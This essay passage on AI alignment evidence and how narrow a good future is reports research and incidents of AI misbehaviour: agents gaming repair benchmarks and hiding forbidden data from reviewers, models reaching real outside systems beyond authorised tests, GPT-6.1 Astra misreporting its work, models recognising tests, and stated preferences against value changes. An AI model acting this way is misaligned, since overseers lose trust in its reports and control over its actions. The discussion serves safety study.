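where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a larger β means a heavier penalty. Suppose that a model would answer an insult kindly 10% of the time and cruelly 90% of the time, and that the kind answer scores higher by 5β. The odds of a kind answer go up by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the model now answers kindly 94% of the time. That 148 does for answers what k did for futures in the arithmetic on selection.

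One argument for optimism is that pretraining gives a model human notions of kindness and fairness, so developers need only modest rewards to bring out behaviour that fits them. Humane goals should therefore be much more likely than if the model's goals were picked at random. This is hard to dispute, but humane goals could still be unlikely if they start as a tiny share of the possibilities.

### Where reward and intention part

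Training with a reward makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well. If raters give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody asked for it. The reward only approximates what developers want, and a more capable system has more ways to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Even a perfect score in training does not show which goal a model has acquired. For example, the goal could be "tell users the truth" or "tell users what the raters will accept as true". When the raters can check the facts, both goals produce the same answers and earn the same reward. The answers differ only on questions that the raters can't check, so more training of the same kind would not reveal which goal the model had. A much more capable system would spend more of its time on such questions.

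In 2025 Betley and co-authors reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task produced hostile answers well beyond that task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, since it affects some test questions much more than others. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the wider damage, but did not find a run that fitted the training examples as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

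The damage was partly predictable, though, from a model's internal activity before the narrow training. Zhang and colleagues used that activity on a test question to predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted the activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. A model's conduct therefore looks less like a collection of separate habits than the two-goals example might suggest. That offers some hope that good behaviour spreads too, but a developer who accidentally rewards minor bad behaviour may end up with a model that behaves much worse.

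### Coherent preferences, and which ones

All this talk of goals assumes that models have some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the assumption by writing 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, for a great many pairs, and swapped the order of the options to allow for any habit of picking the first. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

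P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When the formula fits well, a single ranking explains most of the model's choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

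Larger models also had more similar preferences, which is good evidence against treating AI goals as independent random draws. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. But the values that models share need not be humane. Using answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that the model valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. In the same answers, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

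Larger models tended to have stronger preferences against gaining power by coercion, though some of the capable models were exceptions. They also tended to have stronger preferences against future changes to their own values, which could make mistakes harder to correct later. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

All of these are stated preferences. If a model has to reply "A" or "B" to questions about lives, its answers will imply an exchange rate, whether or not such a rate would guide its actions. Retraining may also remove the strange values. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

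### Repairing ten known failures

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested deliberate repair on a larger scale. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to repair these failures and tried them on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

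Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed on each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests). Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing well on an easy test and ignoring the rest.

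For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to a summary by Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Mitigated failures were also not necessarily eliminated. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

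Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies will need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. This supports the hopeful premise that a small amount of training can bring out what a model already contains, at least for behaviour that a test can measure.

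However, the agents sometimes pursued a high score instead of the purpose behind it, which is worrying because developers might trust such agents to align their successors. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent ran the same model again so that random variation might raise its score, and one called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the reviewer would not notice it. No cheating attempt became a reported method. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that methods tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise.

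### The developers' own record in 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, achieved the best results of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". However, it also reports that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested.

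In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of the company's most capable general-access model as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, changed the rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one need not be malicious, but its good behaviour then depends on correctly judging which systems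 are real.

The rating concerns harm, so it can be low even if alignment is doubtful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists anyway. The first claim becomes weaker as models become more capable. To support the second, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, cites researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. Emergent misalignment shows that broad hostility is easier to produce, though it is also easier to notice. Outsiders did not check the second claim for Opus 5.5. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how far the model could speed up AI research and did not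 attempt to assess its alignment.

OpenAI's record that September was worse. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. If rewards for persistence had weakened the model's restraint, that would fit the theory, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's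 release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company intends to find the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

In July, OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. Write the probability that a system is aligned as odds, and multiply by the likelihood ratio:

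odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | aligned) / P(evidence | misaligned).

If a system has even odds of being aligned before testing, and good test results are twice as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one, those results raise the odds of alignment to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If a misaligned system would look nearly as good, so that good results are only 1.2 times as likely from an aligned system, the odds rise to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%.

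A model's ability to recognise tests can account for the difference. Suppose an aligned system always behaves well, while a misaligned one behaves well in every test it recognises and in half of the others. If the misaligned system recognises none, good behaviour in a test is twice as likely from the aligned system as from the misaligned one. If it recognises two-thirds, it behaves well in five-sixths of all tests, and the ratio drops to 1.2.

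Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. A November 2026 forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), drew attention to Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages can't go straight into the formula, because a model that thinks nothing is real might behave either worse or better. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The blogger thezvi had already suggested, in *Claude Opus 5*, that Opus 5's excellent results might mainly show that it is the best test taker.

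Failures can tell us more than passes. Suppose an aligned system passes a test 96% of the time and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time. A pass is then only 1.2 times as likely from the aligned system, but a failure is five times as likely from the misaligned one, and would lower a 50% probability that the system is aligned to 17%. The tests on GPT-6.1 Astra were therefore bad news about the model and its training, but better news about OpenAI, which found the problem and held the model back.

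Repeated passes help only if they are independent. Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a 50% probability that a system is aligned to 86%. But if a misaligned system passes all ten because it recognises tests of that kind, they may be worth little more than one. In that case, other kinds of evidence are more valuable than more passes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who look for failures, and acknowledges that each method falls short.

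### Beyond present systems

Evidence about today's models applies to much more capable ones only if the same processes keep working, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Developers can correct only what they can check, and they can check less of a system's work once it is more capable than its checkers. A weak system with bad goals gains little by acting on them because people would notice and retrain it, but a stronger one might succeed. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence when a system has never had the opportunity for serious misbehaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi similarly argues that the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the growth in risk as capabilities outpace alignment techniques.

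Training is also changing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. Their largest increase in model size was by a factor of 4.7, starting from small models. Future systems may also work in large groups, and a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

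This evidence doesn't show that alignment will fail. Better models may understand better what people want, and the results from Chen's agents suggest that such models can also speed up the repairs. But we can't assume that a likelihood ratio measured on one kind of system applies to another.

### From aligned AI to a humane future

Even a perfectly aligned AI could serve a dictator, or a free society that depends on suffering digital minds. Reducing sycophancy or deception makes an AI system serve its users better, but it does not determine what people should use it for.

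Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a humane future is 50% if advanced AI is aligned and 5% if it is not. If the AI is equally likely to be aligned or not, the overall probability is 27.5%. The weaker test result, with its likelihood ratio of 1.2, raises this to about 30%, and the stronger one raises it to about 35%. Even certainty that the AI was aligned would raise it only to 50%.

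## How narrow the target is

If aligned AI gives people what they ask for, whether they reach a good future depends partly on how many possible futures would be good. People could reach one without knowing exactly what they were looking for if the range is wide, but if very few futures would be good, one mistaken belief about what matters might be enough to miss them all.

### One missing value

Yudkowsky (2009) took the second view in *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, both human morals and the ways humans revise them.

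Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except the wish to avoid repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without having any experiences, so nobody would enjoy them, though he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. Each of these minds has most human values, yet the future it creates is dull or empty. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, though he added that not every blow would do this.

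The danger doesn't require malice, only neglect. A system that uses all its resources to get as much as possible of what it values will use none on anything else, unless the other thing happens to be useful. The novelty that people enjoy could be neglected in this way. Every agent has to try new options as well as use the best one it has found, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom is only one way of driving that exploration. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because it helped them, but they now want novelty for its own sake, and an ideal agent needn't.

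The argument is most convincing if one set of goals shapes nearly everything and is pursued to the limit. If a thousand different agents shaped the future, one that never got bored would spoil only its own share. It would also do less harm if it left most of the world alone. Language models learn a good deal about boredom, friendship and discovery from human text, so training may be unlikely to leave out one value entirely, as in these examples, though it could still get many values slightly wrong.

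Yudkowsky welcomed the idea of a galactic civilisation whose inhabitants pursued pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought such a civilisation would come about only if something with the right values worked to create it.

### A scale for futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue more broadly in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could survive, become immensely rich and give everyone most of what they want for themselves, and still end up with a small fraction of what the future could have been worth.

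On their scale, extinction with no morally valuable successors has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed forecast. They call a future worth more than 0.9 "near-best", or a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great".

Gambles define the other values. A future F has the value p if F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. So the best feasible future is twice as good as F if F for certain is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

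This makes "twice as good" a much stronger claim than it sounds. Anyone who values a wonderful future at 0.4 has to say that a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity would be better than getting that wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious on this definition. They add that a gamble can be better in this sense without being right to take, because it may be wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf. The scale also can't represent the views of anyone who thinks some futures can't be compared.

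To measure how narrow the target is, they assume that humanity survives but that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is "fussy" if, by its standards, a mostly-great future would be very unlikely under these assumptions, say below 1%. The more likely such a future would be, the more "easygoing" the view is. A narrow target doesn't by itself mean that a mostly-great future is unlikely, because people might deliberately work towards one.

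### What could be wrong with utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is the "common-sense utopia", a society that many people would call close to ideal. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They settle conflicts by bargaining, science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which this society, or one much like it, could still fall far short of ideal.

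The most obvious way a good future could fall far short of the best one is by being too small. If a good life adds value wherever someone lives it, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, even though nobody in the smaller civilisation would notice anything missing. Which future is best also depends on how we compare populations. If a population's value is its total wellbeing, the ideal might be an enormous number of modestly happy beings, but if a life adds value only when its wellbeing is above some critical level, that same population could be worth little or even less than nothing.

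People could go wrong by mistreating digital minds or by giving them too much power. If digital minds had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

Differences between theories of wellbeing would also matter more in practice. At present, money, health and education help people whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires or goods such as knowledge and friendship. A civilisation that could design new minds might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who had no knowledge, friends or freedom. This would be close to perfect if wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, but almost worthless if it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

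Some mistakes would look ordinary. For example, people who discounted future benefits by 2% a year would give a benefit a thousand years away less than one five-hundred-millionth of the weight of the same benefit today, so they might use up resources that could have done far more good later.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that most people since the start of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or similar wrongs, and that often even the victims didn't recognise them as wrong. Serious wrongs can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Today's world looks deeply flawed to environmentalists, socialists, religious conservatives and opponents of abortion, though for different reasons. These views can't all be right, but someone who thinks wealth and freedom are enough disagrees with many moral traditions.

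They also offer a psychological reason to distrust the feeling that utopia is within reach. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and find that a good deal is still missing. The same could happen to a civilisation. This explains how people might overestimate a future they haven't reached, but it doesn't show that they are doing so.

### Multiplying five factors

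One flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future if its good features multiply instead of adding up. A person with good health, close friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may have a level of wellbeing much nearer the average than the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that whole futures may be similar. In their toy model, the value of a future is

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ,

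where each X measures one feature, such as happiness, autonomy or diversity. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02.

With five factors, the mean value of V is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use this as the best feasible future in the example, although their definition uses the 99.99th. A mostly-great future then needs a value of at least 0.24. The probability that V exceeds some value v is

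P(V > v) = 1 − v(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), with t = −ln v.

For v = 0.24, about 1.5% of futures are mostly-great. If we use the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64, the share is about 0.6%.

These low figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. The factors may instead rise and fall together, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about freedom and population. In the extreme case, all five factors are always equal, and V is the fifth power of a single random number. The mean is then 1/6, more than five times as high. The 99.9th percentile is 0.995, and 13% of futures reach at least half of that, because the random number only has to be above 0.87.

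We can vary the other assumptions in the same way:

| Model with five factors | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures reaching half of that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Always equal, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Independent, from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| Independent, from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.59 | 0.87 | 98% |

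The model produces a narrow target only if the features multiply, vary separately and often turn out badly. It shows how a future could do well on most counts and still lose most of its value. But nobody has measured the factors, so the 1.5% is not an estimate.

### Linear views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through the main kinds of moral view to see which are fussy. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. A future's value is then roughly

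(share of accessible resources used) × (average efficiency of use),

where an efficiency of 1 means that every resource goes to the best possible use. Both numbers have to be high. A civilisation that used 70% of the resources would need an average efficiency above 71% to be mostly-great.

Most of the futures that people imagine are too small to come close to the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best possible future.

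They expect the second number to be low as well, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, and they think Russell was probably exaggerating. But their argument requires only a modest chance that some use of resources is a million times better than the rest, which is enough to make the expected gap enormous.

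### Views with an upper limit

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. One way to avoid this awkward conclusion is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. If a common-sense utopia is already near the limit, the target should be easy to hit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are fussy too.

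If value has an upper limit, how narrow the target is depends first on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Over such a small change, even a curve that eventually levels off is almost straight, so in practice the view is linear.

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. In that case it matters how good and bad things combine. For example, value could follow the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which levels off at 1, with x measured in star systems. One star system full of good lives then has a value of f(1), or about 0.63, so a common-sense utopia around a single star is already mostly-great. But suppose a civilisation spreads over all 10²² stars that humanity could affect, with flourishing everywhere except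 for one star system full of misery. If we apply the function to goods and bads separately and then subtract, the value is about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so misery in one part in 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly-great. If misery counts for more than happiness, even less misery is enough.

If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the function, the single miserable system makes almost no difference, and the view is easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, if millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one small utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. They also argue that if there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view may favour extinction, since a small chance of an immense disaster can outweigh a large chance of utopia. And because it counts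 only humanity's contribution, it can rank one option above another that gives the universe as a whole better odds at every level of value.

These are real difficulties, but linear views have their own, including the 0.001% gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe easygoing views as a narrow slice of the plausible ones. That is a weak argument by itself, since counting moral views is no better a guide to probability than counting possible futures. The case has to depend on the objections to each view, and readers will disagree about which implausible result is easiest to accept.

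Someone who can't decide between the views might average them. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal credence to three views: a linear view, on which a common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, and two views with an upper limit on value, on which it has a value of 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as a mostly-great future.

But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption. When astronomers began to realise in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's influence on familiar choices by the same factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill think fairer methods make the gap larger on the linear view. If the gap counts a hundred times as much on that view,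 the average for common-sense utopia drops to less than 0.02.

The method used to compare moral views can also reverse a practical choice. The paper compares a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction, with a bold one. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. It is far worse than extinction under one method and far better than the safe option under another. The paper draws no strong conclusion from this.

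### Survival and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) gives rough figures that he describes as close to his own views. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, where surviving means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment or any other near-total loss of value. If humanity survives, he expects the future to be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one.

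If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are on average 10% as good as the best possible future, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If the chance of survival is instead 99% and the average value is 1%, making surviving futures as good as possible would do almost 10,000 times as much good as removing the risks.

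The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% is a judgement based on arguments about narrow targets and about what people will try to achieve. The ratios also compare complete solutions to two problems, and nobody knows how to solve either. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his approach is that we may not be able to do much to improve the futures in which we survive.

### What readers objected to

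The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, spent a week on the series in April 2026. Tremlett (2026) announced the week in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, and Moorhouse answered questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*.

One reader thought that future people would differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on average. Moorhouse replied that several more hopeful positions are coherent. You might trust future people to discover what is truly valuable, or to reach the conclusions you would reach after long reflection. You might want only your own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. Or what you want might be so easy for others to provide that you could get it by trade. He thought these positions weaker than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". He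 also said that he and MacAskill had left out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

Another reader accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether to aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an island that the ship may well miss. The reader preferred to improve the ship, so that society would keep moving towards better waters even if it never reached the island. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't do whatever gives the highest chance of a great future. Giving one group all the power and hoping it chose well might be such a strategy, and it would do great harm if it failed. He hoped that aiming high and making steady improvements would usually call for similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader pointed out that the two aims can conflict,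 since the best place nearby may lie in the opposite direction from the best place of all.

### Humane futures with low scores

The common-sense utopia is humane if it lasts, but on a linear view it is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. The 0.0001 in the example is generous, since one star out of 10²² would give a far smaller number. If such a society never expanded, it would even count as an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense on a strict linear view, because most of humanity's potential would be permanently lost.

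Moorhouse warned in the discussion that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible future's value need not be barren. Even at a hundred-thousandth, he wrote, the joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could far exceed everything good humanity has known so far.

A low expected value therefore doesn't imply a low probability of a humane future. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of another kind of humane future worth 0.8, and a 25% chance of an inhumane future worth nothing. The probability of a humane future is then 75%, however much common-sense utopia is worth. But the expected value is about 4% of the best if common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and 60% if it is worth 0.8.

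A high score doesn't guarantee a humane future either. A civilisation could fill all 20 billion galaxies and put 99% of them to the best possible use, while the other 1%, or 200 million galaxies, contain only equally intense misery. The beings in those 200 million galaxies would not have been treated decently, but if suffering and happiness have equal weight, a linear view still gives this future a value of 0.98, which makes it a eutopia. MacAskill would give bad things roughly four to ten times the weight of good ones, which lowers the value to between 0.95 and 0.89.

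The target for a humane future is therefore different and probably much wider. A civilization could reach it without settling distant galaxies or putting every star to its best use, but not if it mistreated digital minds, banned important freedoms or permanently fixed the values of whoever held power first. A humane future still has to combine good lives, freedom, decent treatment of other beings and durability. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 41% if they were independent, 80% if they always held or failed together, and 20% if no two ever failed at once.

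## Whether society would aim at good outcomes

Very few ways of arranging metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers work towards flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which MacAskill and Moorhouse continue the argument of *No Easy Eutopia*, uses this comparison to warn against a hasty conclusion. Even if very few futures would be mostly-great (worth more than half as much as the best feasible one), people might reach one by aiming at it. The optimistic argument has three premises:

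1. People with power will want whatever outcome is best.
2. They will find out which outcomes are best.
3. They will have the means to bring those outcomes about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the combination of the first two "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". If it happened, even a world dictator might bring about a great future, because he would work out what was good and come to want it. A surprising number of their early readers believed this.

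### Means and motives

The third premise is the easiest to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that after AGI arrives, the people who make society's decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

Wealth also gives the first premise some support, because spending on oneself usually brings diminishing returns sooner than spending on others. For illustration, take a woman whose satisfaction is

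ln(c) + g/1,000,000,

where c is the number of dollars she spends on herself each year and g is the number she gives away. An extra dollar spent on herself adds about 1/c, so she keeps the first million and gives away everything beyond it. On an income of $500,000 she gives nothing, on $2 million she gives half, and on $1 billion she gives 99.9%, although she cares no more about others than before.

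But some selfish wants have no limit. A rich person might want thousands of blissful copies of himself, galaxies as collector's items, or bigger monuments than a rival's. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't make people much more generous.

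People may also want good things without wanting whatever is best. Someone who campaigns against poverty might carry on even if she learned that another cause mattered more. A superintelligent adviser could redirect her only if she also cared about doing what is best, whatever that turned out to be. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger. This weakens the hope that reflection will lead people to the best possible future, but a world full of people who favour their partners could easily be humane.

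### With and without moral facts

The second premise is true only if there are moral truths to discover. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and antirealists deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence on moral views is doubtful whichever side is right.

If moral realism is true, careful thinkers with superintelligent help may well reach the same moral beliefs, but the truth may be so far from what people already want that it seems alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong automatically motivates a person, at least somewhat, to avoid it. If it doesn't, everyone might agree about what is right but not do it, much as people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. If it does, people might prefer not to learn the truth, since learning it would change what they want.

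If there are no moral facts, the best a person can hope for is that others will come to share the values she would hold after reflection. But people start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. One person may give more weight to simple theories, while another refuses to move far from her first opinions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If there were ten such questions and the two had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

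Disagreement between utilitarians matters for reaching a near-best future, because a single disagreement may be enough to lose most of the value. It matters much less for reaching a humane future, because utilitarians who disagree would still want to end torture and poverty.

Many people hold a middle position, in which humans would converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than either extreme. They think shared human preferences are too weak to make all humans converge completely. Something stronger, such as decisive moral arguments, might do so, but it should also work on many non-human minds.

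### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a way for a superintelligence to act on humanity's considered wishes without assuming that everyone would agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea from facts to character. He defines humanity's extrapolated volition as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He contrasts "human", meaning what we are, with "humane", meaning what we, as humans, wish we were.

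The AI would act only where these wishes cohere, and three things weaken its authority to act. "Spread" means that the AI can't predict what someone would want, "muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" means that the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence isn't a majority vote. The AI would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to prevent something. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it must stop safely instead of guessing.

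So the proposal could be safe without moral convergence, although it would achieve less. An AI following it might prevent mass torture, because nearly everyone would object to torture, but have no authority to fill the galaxies with one group's idea of bliss. Much would still depend on how the designers set up the extrapolation, and people could disagree about that too.

### Would human values diverge too?

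Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift far from ours when it reflects on them, even if its training made it behave kindly. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't happen to humans.

People with different values can act alike in familiar situations but very differently when they pursue those values to the limit. Carlsmith illustrates this with the blogger Scott Alexander's example of trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green Lines both run from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, people who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering can work together on curing diseases, but with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

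Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky counts among the mistakes that would destroy nearly all value. Nobody has shown that people's values start close enough together to converge, though they start closer to each other than to an AI's. Carlsmith calls the claim that people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

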